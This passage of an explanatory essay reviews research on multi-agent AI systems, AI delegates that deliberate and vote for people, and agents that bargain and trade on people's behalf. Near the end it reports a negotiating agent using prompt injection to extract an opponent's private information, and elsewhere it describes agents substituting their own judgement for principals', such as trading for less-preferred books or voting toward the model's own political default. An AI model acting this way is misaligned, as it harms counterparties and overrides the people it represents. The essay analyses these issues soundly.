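Papers from 2023 and 2024 raised hopes that copies of a model would answer better after debating one another, but a 2024 study found that debate did not reliably beat simpler methods. Many reported gains also came from groups that used more computing than the single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave single agents and groups the same limit on thinking tokens, the word fragments a model generates while reasoning, and tested them on questions that required combining several facts. With 1,000 tokens, one agent averaged 41.8% across four models and two sets of questions, while debate averaged 38.8%, a chain of agents passing messages 37.9%, and a panel with a judge 33.3%. With 10,000 tokens, debate and the panel had nearly caught up with the single agent, but the chain had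 not.

Tran and Kiela attribute the groups' losses to missing context. An agent that writes a message compresses what it knows, and the reader sees only the message. An agent with the full information could write the same message and decide as the reader would, so its best possible decision is at least as good as the reader's. This proof assumes that agents make ideal use of what they read, but real models lose track of long or messy material. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words and word fragments in the material with random ones, the chain of workers beat the single agent. The proof also doesn't cover agents that collect information the single agent never had.

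In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested such agents on tasks that require tools. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and structure, and matched the total number of reasoning rounds. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for three kinds of group. In finance, for example, the single agent averaged 34.9% and a group with a coordinator averaged 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%.

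| Task | One agent | Central coordinator | Peers who debate | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

How well the work divides explains the best and worst results. Financial analysis divides easily, so one agent can study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, before the coordinator combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, and the agents used their budget on invented subtasks, such as checking an inventory they could all already see.

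The average change in performance across all tasks and structures was −0.3%, but results varied widely. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The tests used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Today's single agents are stronger, so groups probably have less room to improve on them on the same tasks. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained less than 40% of the variation in results.

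Groups can also catch errors or spread them. The agents with no contact did worst on most tasks, but the program that collected their work joined it together without comparing or voting, so this is weak evidence about independent checking. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that coordination failures multiplied errors in the agents' working records by 17.2 in these groups and by 4.4 in groups with a coordinator. The difference in failed tasks was much smaller, with the groups' failure rates about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Groups also needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens to match one agent's performance.

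### Wider search and conformity

The strongest recent evidence for groups comes from tasks where a program can score every attempt. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 agents twelve hours on each of twelve problems, including mathematical proofs and faster code for graphics chips. The agents worked alone or in ten teams of ten, and on four problems also as one team of 100. Team members shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles. In every case only the best result counted.

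The ten teams beat the 100 individuals on ten of the twelve problems and scored 27% higher on average. They also beat the single large team by 8% to 30% on all four problems where the researchers tested it. Giving one agent more time did not produce similar gains. On a problem about classifying the nodes of a network, the average agent scored 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve.

A calculation for that problem shows why the middle option won. The expected best result is the average score plus a bonus for luck, which grows with the number of separate attempts and with how much their scores vary. One team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gets no bonus. Single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 agents should be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, or roughly 82. Teams averaged 79.0 with a standard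 deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, or roughly 92. The teams' actual advantage was slightly larger than this calculation predicts.

An average team of ten scored 79.0, while the best of ten separate agents scored only 69.1, so luck cannot explain the whole gain. The members evidently learned from one another's posts about what had worked and failed. But copying narrows the search. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes, and agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. Wang and colleagues think this helps a small team but makes a large one settle on a solution too early. However, they ran each larger team size only one to five times, and the biggest teams' forum index listed only the newest and unread posts, which may have hurt those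 teams' performance.

Conformity does more damage when no program can identify the best answer. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which agents yielded more often to larger majorities, and in which teams settled on compromises worse than their best member's answer. Lee and colleagues describe agents that revised their choices when they were unsure and their peers seemed confident. Each time an agent yields, the group loses an independent judgement, even though the number of votes stays the same. Collecting each agent's answer privately before any discussion would at least preserve a record of those judgements.

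Adding a manager made the teams perform worse on all three problems where Wang and colleagues tried it, which appears to contradict the finance results. The likely reason is that their agents were all working on the same problem, so there was little to divide. The workers also had to wait for the manager and could not see one another's discoveries. A designer needs to know whether the work splits into parts before choosing between a coordinator and a group of peers.

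### The test a designer should run

The evidence is too dependent on the task for a designer to rely on averages from other people's experiments. The designer should compare three systems on the same new cases, with the same budget for each:

- one strong agent that may spend the whole budget;
- the same agent sampled several times, with a vote or an automatic check to choose the answer;
- the proposed group, with its coordinator, messages and failed runs all charged to the budget.

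Repeated sampling is the easiest comparison to leave out. If it does as well as the group, the benefit comes from extra attempts, and the agents don't need to communicate. If the group beats both a single agent and repeated sampling, the designer can find out which part is responsible by removing the coordinator and the messages one at a time.

Small trials can mislead, because it takes roughly 900 cases per system to tell one that is right 85% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, or fewer if both systems tend to fail on the same cases. The designer should also record which cases each agent gets wrong before it sees the others' answers, and calculate *r*, the correlation between the agents' errors. If *r* is 0.4, no number of similar agents will be worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

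For the clinic, the single agent would be one scheduler that receives the needs of all 200 patients, and the group would be 200 agents competing for appointments. The scheduler has an advantage in principle because it has every patient's information at once. It loses that advantage if patients tell their own agents things they would not tell the clinic, or if they exaggerate their symptoms to move up the queue. The trial therefore needs real patients who know which system will use their answers.

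## Having agents deliberate and vote for people

A vote has to reflect what different people want, so a single strong agent can't replace one, though it may answer factual questions as well as a group does. When agents deliberate or vote for people, the main test is whether each agent takes the position that the person it represents would have taken.

### Mediator, delegate or simulated public

Suppose the clinic's 200 patients have to decide whether urgent cases should jump the queue. With an AI mediator, the patients write down their own views and a model drafts a rule that as many of them as possible can accept. This saves the work of a human facilitator, who would struggle to combine 200 opinions. The patients still have to read, write and come back for later rounds, so those with the least spare time may not take part.

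With delegates, each patient's agent learns the patient's views in advance and takes part when the patient is away. This also saves the patient's time, but an agent can record a wrong opinion in the patient's name without the patient noticing.

The clinic could also simulate a public debate by generating 200 artificial patients from its records of age, sex and occupation and having them argue. This is cheap and takes minutes, but no real patient has said anything, agreed to anything or had a chance to correct the result.

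When software deliberates for people, they also lose the practice they would get from doing it themselves. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that citizens' assemblies build capacities that people keep only through practice. An AI mediator preserves some of that practice because people still write, criticise and vote, but an AI delegate that does these things for them preserves very little.

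### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will reach agreement if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions.

About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model, trained on how earlier participants ranked such statements, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system then uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election, under a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The participants rank the leading statements themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system revises the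 statement, and they vote again. The system uses the predicted rankings only to select drafts, and the participants' own votes decide the outcome.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and trained one member of each to mediate, with the promise of a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants endorsed them more strongly even after a correction for length. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, since the human mediators were trained participants and not professionals. Critiques clearly improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time, and in a separate experiment they ranked revisions higher when the machine had been given their critiques. Groups also ended up less divided, which did not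 happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator.

At first, the system represented minority views roughly in proportion to their support, and after the critiques it gave them extra weight. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the system's success to the simulated election. They add that its small, dated prediction model did better than a large general-purpose one because they had trained it on people's actual rankings. The election's fairness depends on the model predicting everyone's rankings equally accurately, and models may do worse for people who write in non-standard English.

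To reach larger groups, they suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. However, a view that 10% of residents hold might have only one supporter at each table, and if the tables' statements leave it out, it won't reach the later stages.

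Other critics question the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that Habermas did not want deliberation structured towards consensus. It also describes Palomo Hernández's argument that choosing what to optimise already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. A group split three to two may learn more from a clear account of its disagreement than from a statement that all five can sign. Pol.is, an older platform, provides such an account by having people vote on each other's statements and mapping the clusters of opinion.

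### Habermolt, step by step

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) moved from mediation to delegation with a public website where agents deliberate for absent users. The agent first interviews its user and records what it learns in a memory, a text document it carries from one deliberation to the next. It looks through the open deliberations on a schedule the user sets and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient. It then writes an opinion in the user's name without contacting them. A user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent then interviews them about that topic before taking part.

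Agents can read all the opinions in a deliberation and propose a group statement if they find an important position missing. Every agent then ranks the statements, and the website picks a winner by the Schulze method. A statement wins if it beats each of the others in a one-to-one comparison. If none does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories.

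Users can edit their agent's memory, opinion, ranking or proposed statement at any time, and the website recalculates the winner. The website places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next look at it. A weekly email shows each user the recent action by their agent that a model judged most likely to misrepresent them.

When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. They measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the software finds no difference in meaning. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users had connected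 from outside scored 0.747, although these agents probably ran on a wider range of models. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive.

The likely explanation is that agents fill gaps in what they know about a user with the model's own view of the topic, which also makes their errors correlated. The comparison is not conclusive, because it includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, people may ask for an interview when their views are unusual, and no one checked the opinions against what the users would have written.

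Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten deliberations. Two models judged whether each statement fitted each agent's profile and opinion better than a baseline statement written by a single model. They also rated how easily a policymaker could act on the statement, from 1 to 5. The table shows the two most instructive methods.

| Method | Judge | Share of agents preferring it to the baseline | Actionability |
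|---|---|---|---|
| Agents propose and rank | GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 2.2 |
| Agents propose and rank | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 3.9 |
| One model, told to be specific | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between making a statement representative and making it actionable. Naming a deadline or a responsible body will lose some supporters, and statements that represent everyone's views tend to be vague. The size of the trade-off is uncertain, because it was large according to one judge and small according to the other. Both judges also assessed agreement among the agents, not among their users.

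Correction is the weakest part of the design. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been content with their agents' opinions or may never have looked at them. The website also can't distinguish a user correcting the agent from a user who has had a change of mind. An edit to the agent's memory affects only future opinions, so users have to find and fix earlier ones separately, which takes more work as the agent submits more of them.

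### When nobody real takes part

If agents with real users drift towards a common view, artificial citizens will probably do so even more. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) put eight policy questions from national surveys to agents with 640 Korean profiles. With the main model, support for a policy differed by an average of 29 percentage points between a demographic group of agents and the matching group of people. Where the surveys showed one group favouring a position more than another, the agents matched the direction of the difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. Agents within a group also varied less than people do. With the original questionnaire, two agents of the same sex, age, education and region gave the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two such people.

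The researchers then ran debates among groups of six agents, with three on each side. Between 35% and 50% of agents changed position over three rounds. In a control condition, each agent could see only its own earlier contributions. For five of the six models, these groups ended up with almost the same balance of opinion as the groups in the ordinary debates, so most of the changes did not depend on other agents' arguments.

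Restating an agent's starting position in a single line sharply reduced changes in its position. A delegate that gets regular reminders of its principal's view will represent that view more faithfully, but the discussion will hardly affect it. Without reminders, it may change its position for reasons unrelated to the discussion.

The hardest test compared agents with a panel of South Korean citizens who deliberated in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue, and 59.2% after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real survey records and took them through similar stages using six models. Initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% across the models, but all six ended with a majority for halting construction, with support for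 resuming between 31% and 49%. All six could give the real panel's recommendation when asked directly, and disguising the plant's name barely helped.

The agents had only five facts about each respondent, and the real session included experts, questions and moderators. The result is therefore stronger evidence against replacing the public with agents based on demographic profiles than against using delegates that have interviewed their users. Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to collect arguments for people to consider, since the agents produced varied reasons on both sides. They had no data to test whether real people would give the same reasons.

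### Following people's views or judging their interests

A designer also has to decide what a faithful agent should do when its principal seems mistaken. Political theorists call a representative who follows constituents' views a delegate, and one who uses independent judgement a trustee. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, telling his electors that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to their opinion betrays them.

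*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles using 100 invented American voters. For mirroring, a model predicted how each voter would vote. For trusteeship, it scored how well off the voter would be under "yes" and "no" in several future periods. One version added up the scores for six five-year periods, multiplying each period's score by *α*^*t*, where *t* counts from 0 and *α* lies between 0 and 1. A low *α* favours the near future. Suppose there are only two periods, and "yes" scores 40 and then 70, while "no" scores 55 and then 50. The trustee votes "yes" if 40 + 70*α* is greater than 55 + 50*α*, which happens when *α* is above 0.75, so the vote here depends on what value someone chooses for *α*.

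On contested questions, trustees that emphasised the long term moved towards the model's default position. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% among mirroring agents to 92% among trustees. The change was largest for voters whose views were furthest from the model's default. Republican profiles matched it 19% of the time under mirroring and about 62% under trusteeship, while the rate for Democratic profiles fell from 92% to 86%. Where experts broadly agree, as on vaccination and carbon emissions, the same shift brought votes closer to the expert position. Republican profiles' agreement with experts on these questions rose from 68% to 87%.

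The voters were invented, so the results don't show whether real people would accept such judgement, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Still, the model's idea of a person's interests and its own political leanings moved votes in the same direction, and a principal who sees only the vote can't tell the two influences apart. A reasonable compromise is to let an agent advise as a trustee but vote as its principal instructs.

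### Predicting real votes

Agents can predict real people's choices better than some simple rules. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from volunteers who chose between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Language models trained further on some of these choices predicted the rest more accurately than a rule that voters always prefer proposals from the candidate on their political side. The models also improved estimates of what the whole group wanted when only a sample had answered. This supports the hope that agents could free voters from accepting a party's whole programme, although strict party loyalty is a rule that is easy to outperform.

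Other high scores measure how often an agent's vote matches the final outcome. In *DAO-AI* (2025), an agent voted on 3,382 proposals in online organisations whose members vote on how to run them. It matched the outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. This measure doesn't show how well an agent represents people on the losing side, because an agent that always backed the winning side would score 100%.

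The direction of the errors also matters. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tested a language model as a voting adviser in Germany. Just under 70% of the model's recommendations matched an expert model, but it seemed to favour the far-right AfD over smaller parties such as Die Linke. The American trustees leaned the other way, so a designer can't assume that all models lean the same way on all sets of questions.

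*Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) gives a formula for this pull. The agent states, on average, the position *λθ* + (1 − *λ*)*μ*, where *θ* is the person's true position and *μ* is the model's prior expectation. The weight *λ* rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. For example, if a person is at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, the model's prior is 40 and *λ* is 0.5, the agent will on average state 60.

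Revealing more takes effort, so people whose views are far from the prior have to work harder to be represented than people close to it, who lose little by saying little. In the two-person version that Chen and colleagues analyse, the combined loss from decisions that don't fit people's preferences is never smaller with agents than with direct participation. Agents can still be worthwhile in the model because they save people time.

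### How a majority can lose

Suppose 60 of 100 people favour option A and 40 favour option B. Each person has a delegate, and all the delegates run on a model that tends to choose B. On each side, 30% of the delegates have too little information about the people they represent, so they default to B.

On A's side, 18 of the 60 delegates fall back and vote for B, leaving 42 votes for A. On B's side, 12 delegates also fall back, but they still vote for B, so B wins 58 to 42.

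The delegates cast 82 of the 100 votes correctly. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) report the same 82% accuracy for a model that predicted the stances of 90 people from interviews, although they used its predictions to teach consensus-building, not to cast votes. If the delegates had instead made random errors for 18% of the voters on each side, A would have received about 60 × 0.82 + 40 × 0.18 = 56 votes and won. A loses its majority because the errors all go against it. As with other correlated errors, adding more voters would not help.

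If a share *f* of delegates falls back on a default vote against A, A receives 60(1 − *f*) of the 100 votes, so it loses once *f* is above one sixth. A default vote for A would also do damage, by making A's mandate look much stronger than it is. If 30% of delegates fell back on it, A would win by 72 to 28.

Abstention would correct the result. If the 30% of delegates that know too little don't vote, A wins by 42 to 28, with the original 60% of the votes cast. Habermolt's agents can similarly stay out of deliberations that their memory doesn't cover. Abstention only works if agents can recognise what they don't know, and if they are about equally likely to abstain whichever side their person supports.

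### What a legitimate scheme needs

Before an agent votes for people, they should consent to it and know whether it will mirror their views or use its own judgement. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing AI voters among small investors, whose fund managers usually vote their shares for them. When the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible in its pilot opted in. People who ignore an invitation have not authorised an agent, so an organiser should not respond to low participation by enrolling everyone else automatically. Whether an imperfect delegate is worth using also depends on what would happen without it. It could increase the influence of investors who now have almost none, but in a public election it might replace a ballot that the person would have cast.

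Delegates need to be accurate for minorities as well as on average. If they are right for 95% of a majority that makes up nine tenths of the population, but for only 60% of the remaining tenth, overall accuracy is still 91.5%. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) compares predicted votes with people's reported votes, both person by person and by racial group. Both checks are necessary because opposite errors can cancel out, so a group's total can be right even when many of its members' votes are wrong. The test leaves out people who didn't vote or chose a third party, so a real scheme would also need to check that its agents don't cast votes for people who would have abstained. Organisers could ask a random sample of 400 principals to cast their own votes. If 60% of them chose A while the delegates gave A 42%, the 18-point gap would be far outside the sample's margin of error of about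 five points.

Correcting an agent's vote has to be easy enough that people do it. In the example, at least nine of the 18 misrepresented A supporters would have to correct their votes for A to win. If they acted as rarely as Habermolt's users, only one or two would. Fulay, Demir and colleagues suggest notifying people of each vote with the reasons for it and letting them correct the agent. Notifying people before their vote is counted would be more useful than notifying them afterwards, particularly when the agent is unsure or the result is likely to be close.

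People will discover some errors only after the decision, so they also need a way to appeal to someone who can change a vote. That person would need the records that Törnberg recommends keeping on every agent, along with what the principal told it. If upheld appeals could change the outcome, as nine could in the example, the organisers should hold the vote again. Existing bodies may not be ready for this work. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation. At the clinic, a panel of patients and staff could hear the appeal, with the old queueing rule staying in force until the panel decides.

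## Having agents bargain and trade for people

A vote gives everyone the same weight, however much they care about the question. Bargaining lets people show how much they care by what they are willing to pay or give up. But it rarely settles disputes that involve many people, because reaching an agreement with all of them takes more time and money than the agreement is worth. AI agents could greatly reduce both.

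### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute privately if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a factory has the legal right to emit smoke. Emitting is worth 100 to the factory and costs each of its 50 neighbours 3, or 150 in total. If the neighbours pay the factory between 100 and 150 to stop, both sides gain, by 50 in total.

Finding the neighbours, agreeing terms and making sure everyone pays all carry transaction costs. If these come to 2 per neighbour, or 100 in total, they exceed the gain of 50 and the smoke continues. If agents cut them to 0.1 per neighbour, or 5 in total, a gain of 45 remains. Each neighbour could then pay the factory 2.40, for example. The factory would receive 120 and be 20 better off, and each neighbour would be 0.50 better off after bargaining costs. Any bargaining cost below 1 per neighbour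 leaves some gain to share.

If the neighbours had a legal right to clean air instead, the factory would have to pay them at least 150 for permission worth only 100, so the smoke would stop in that case too. The law in this example affects only who would have to pay. Coase treated a world without transaction costs as a theoretical benchmark and knew that real bargaining falls short of it.

### Krier's proposal

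In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that personal agents could bring the real world much closer to the benchmark. Each person would have an agent that learns their preferences through conversation and bargains with other people's agents in the background. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

If a child on your street had asthma, for example, a delivery truck's agent would be quoted a higher price for driving down it and would compare that with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needed to get to hospital, the agents would lower the price to clear the way. In a part of London where residents had closed the roads to cars at certain times, taxis could pay to cut through. A developer who wanted to put up an ugly building would have to offer the homeowners a price they would accept, and would build only if the site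 was worth that much.

Krier objects to uniform rules because planners lack the necessary information. No official knows that you will put up with loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday, and a ban treats trivial and intolerable harms alike. Krier still wants a state that defines what people own, enforces contracts and forbids acts that no payment could make up for, such as releasing a deadly pathogen.

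### Hidden valuations and free riding

The factory example assumes that everyone knows how much the smoke harms everyone else. In practice, people know only their own losses and may gain by misstating them. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this alone can prevent worthwhile deals, even if bargaining is free.

Suppose the factory has only one neighbour. The factory's profit from emitting and the neighbour's loss are each equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, and each side knows only its own figure. A deal is worthwhile whenever the loss exceeds the profit. But the factory is tempted to overstate its profit and the neighbour to understate the loss. If both can walk away and nobody subsidises them, no bargaining rule produces every worthwhile deal. The best possible rule produces a deal only when the loss exceeds the profit by at least 25. It misses about 44%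 of worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable, so the two sides lose only about 16% of the possible gain.

Large groups do much worse. Suppose now that the smoke costs each of the 50 neighbours either 1 or 5, with equal probability, and only that neighbour knows which. Their total loss is still about 150, and they agree to split the factory's price of 100 in proportion to the losses they report. A neighbour who loses 5 would pay about 3.3, but could pay about 0.7 by reporting a loss of 1. If the others are honest, this lie ruins the deal only about once in 6,000 cases. But if everyone reasons this way, the reported losses add up to only 50, which is less than the factory's price, so the factory keeps emitting.

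A better way of splitting the cost helps only a little. The best scheme that every neighbour would willingly join produces a deal about 10% of the time, even though a deal is worthwhile in more than 99.9% of cases. With 500 neighbours and a factory profit of 1,000, the chance of a deal falls below one in a million. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that, in a wide range of such problems, the chance of a deal shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

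Making communication easier doesn't change these results, because the obstacle is the incentive to misreport. Verification could help more. An agent might prove from medical records that a child has asthma, and Krier suggests cryptographic methods that prove such a fact without revealing the records. But no record shows how much the parents would pay for cleaner air.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this problem through its Scaling Trust programme. According to Obadia (2026), the programme aims for a world in which many agents hold people's private information and can cheaply "mobilise, negotiate, and verify" for them, both online and in the physical world. Obadia commented on a draft of Krier's essay, so the two proposals are not entirely independent.

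### Holdouts

If a deal needs everyone's consent, one homeowner can hold out for an absurd price. Krier's first solution is a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. If the developer accepts, every member receives the same price, so overstating one's minimum should only put the deal at risk.

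This works for members whose claims don't set the price. But if the price has to satisfy everyone, the highest claim sets it. Suppose nine homeowners would accept $10,000 each and a tenth would accept $30,000. The developer would have to pay all ten $30,000, or $300,000, although they would have settled for $120,000 in total. If the site is worth $200,000 to the developer, a worthwhile project fails. If it is worth $500,000, the tenth homeowner can gain by asking for more. The club could let nine out of ten members approve a deal, but that would overrule the tenth.

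Krier's second answer is a self-assessed tax, in which people regularly pay a percentage of the value they claim. At 1% a year, a homeowner who raises a claim from $500,000 to $10 million would pay $100,000 a year instead of $5,000. That makes bluffing expensive, but it also penalises people who sincerely care a great deal and can't afford the tax.

Krier would also make homeowners who veto a project compensate the people harmed by the veto, such as future tenants who would have paid lower rents. Agents could find and organise these people, which is nearly impossible today. But the tenants' agents would have their own reasons to exaggerate the losses, so someone would have to check the claims.

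### Unequal wealth and rulers who break promises

How much people will pay depends on how much they have. If each of the factory's neighbours could afford only 1.5, they could offer 75 in total, and the smoke would continue. If they had the right to clean air, they could refuse to sell that right. Krier accepts that who holds the rights at the start therefore affects the outcome, and would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics.

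Krier also proposes publicly funded agents for people who can't afford one, similar to public defenders. Through their agents, 10,000 residents of a poor district could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price for accepting a factory's pollution. This would give them more bargaining power if they have a right to block the pollution, which they could sell. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents would have to pay it to stop, and they could pool only the money they already have.

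Krier would use bidding to settle commercial questions such as delivery routes, but would give each resident one vote on shared values such as the character of a neighbourhood. It is hard to decide which questions belong where. Krier puts neighbourhood character to an equal vote, but then has the developer buy the homeowners' consent to the ugly building. Whoever chooses the method for a dispute will often determine who wins it.

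Governments also can't bind themselves. A national government might promise residents that a road will stay closed to trucks, take their payment and reopen the road a year later. No outside power can enforce the agreement, a problem Krier takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Krier replies that public records would make such betrayals more embarrassing, and that automated audits could expose corruption. Both safeguards depend on auditors whom the government doesn't control. Private platforms raise a similar problem. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town in *Guardrails Between Agents* and found that a central host protected the parties only while it was honest.

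### Shopping in an artificial market

Trials so far have involved ordinary buying and selling, which is easier than settling a dispute among 50 neighbours. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built an artificial market in which some agents bought on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses.

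Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish and parking. A purchase missing even one of these was worth nothing to the customer, and one that included them all was worth twice the average price of its items. If the dish cost $11 on average, a customer who bought it for $10 at a restaurant with parking was $12 better off, while one who paid $8 at a restaurant without parking was $8 worse off. The menus didn't show whether a restaurant had features such as parking, so the agents had to ask.

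When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the greatest possible total benefit for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, but the leading commercial models still beat a simple rule that bought from the cheapest business with the right items, regardless of its features. This supports one part of Krier's case, since the agents' conversations easily uncovered information that people would have found tedious to collect.

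But more options led to worse choices. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality.

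These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may search better. If the bias persists, businesses will spend money to answer quickly instead of improving what they sell. A market operator could prevent this by holding all proposals until a deadline and showing them to the customer's agent together, in random order.

### Trading real goods

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and might buy. Each person's agent was given $100 to spend, and the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals were honoured, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. Participants were mostly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought a man the same model of snowboard he already owned, which asking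 him first would have prevented.

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), examined more closely how well agents know the people they act for. Employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for another. They also ranked ten books themselves so the researchers could check the agents' judgement. After a five-minute chat with an employee, an agent could predict which of two books that person would prefer with 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

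That is a respectable result for such a short chat, but it means an agent would misjudge about 18 of the 45 possible pairs among ten books. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their principals, and less because they traded badly. Under Krier's proposal, bargaining could likewise become easy before agents know what to bargain for. A bad choice of book does little harm, but an agent that misjudges how much a family minds diesel fumes could sell their clean air too cheaply.

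### When one side has the stronger agent

*Project Deal* also included a hidden experiment. The company ran the market four times, and in two of the runs each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. They also completed about two more deals per person. One owner's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the selling agent and $65 when Opus was.

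The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Krier expects users to spot agents that serve them badly and switch to better ones, which they can't do if a bad deal looks like a fair one. The market operator or a regulator would have to compare the prices that different agents get for similar goods, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the gap between agents could be larger or smaller among strangers with more at stake.

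Users can't easily make up for a weak model with better instructions. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or sales. When the researchers re-ran *Project Swap* with different models and instructions, the model again mattered more than the instructions. Agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026). Some cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their principals liked less so that everyone would get one, a decision their principals might have wanted a say in.

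A stronger agent can also attack a weaker one. According to 凤凰网, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents over things like job and rental contracts. In one, an agent tried to extract private information from its opponent through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message to try to get the other model to follow them. Anthropic is reportedly asking law firms how lawyers reconcile loyalty to a client with a fair result, and considering how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of its opponent.

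### What happens when everyone has an agent

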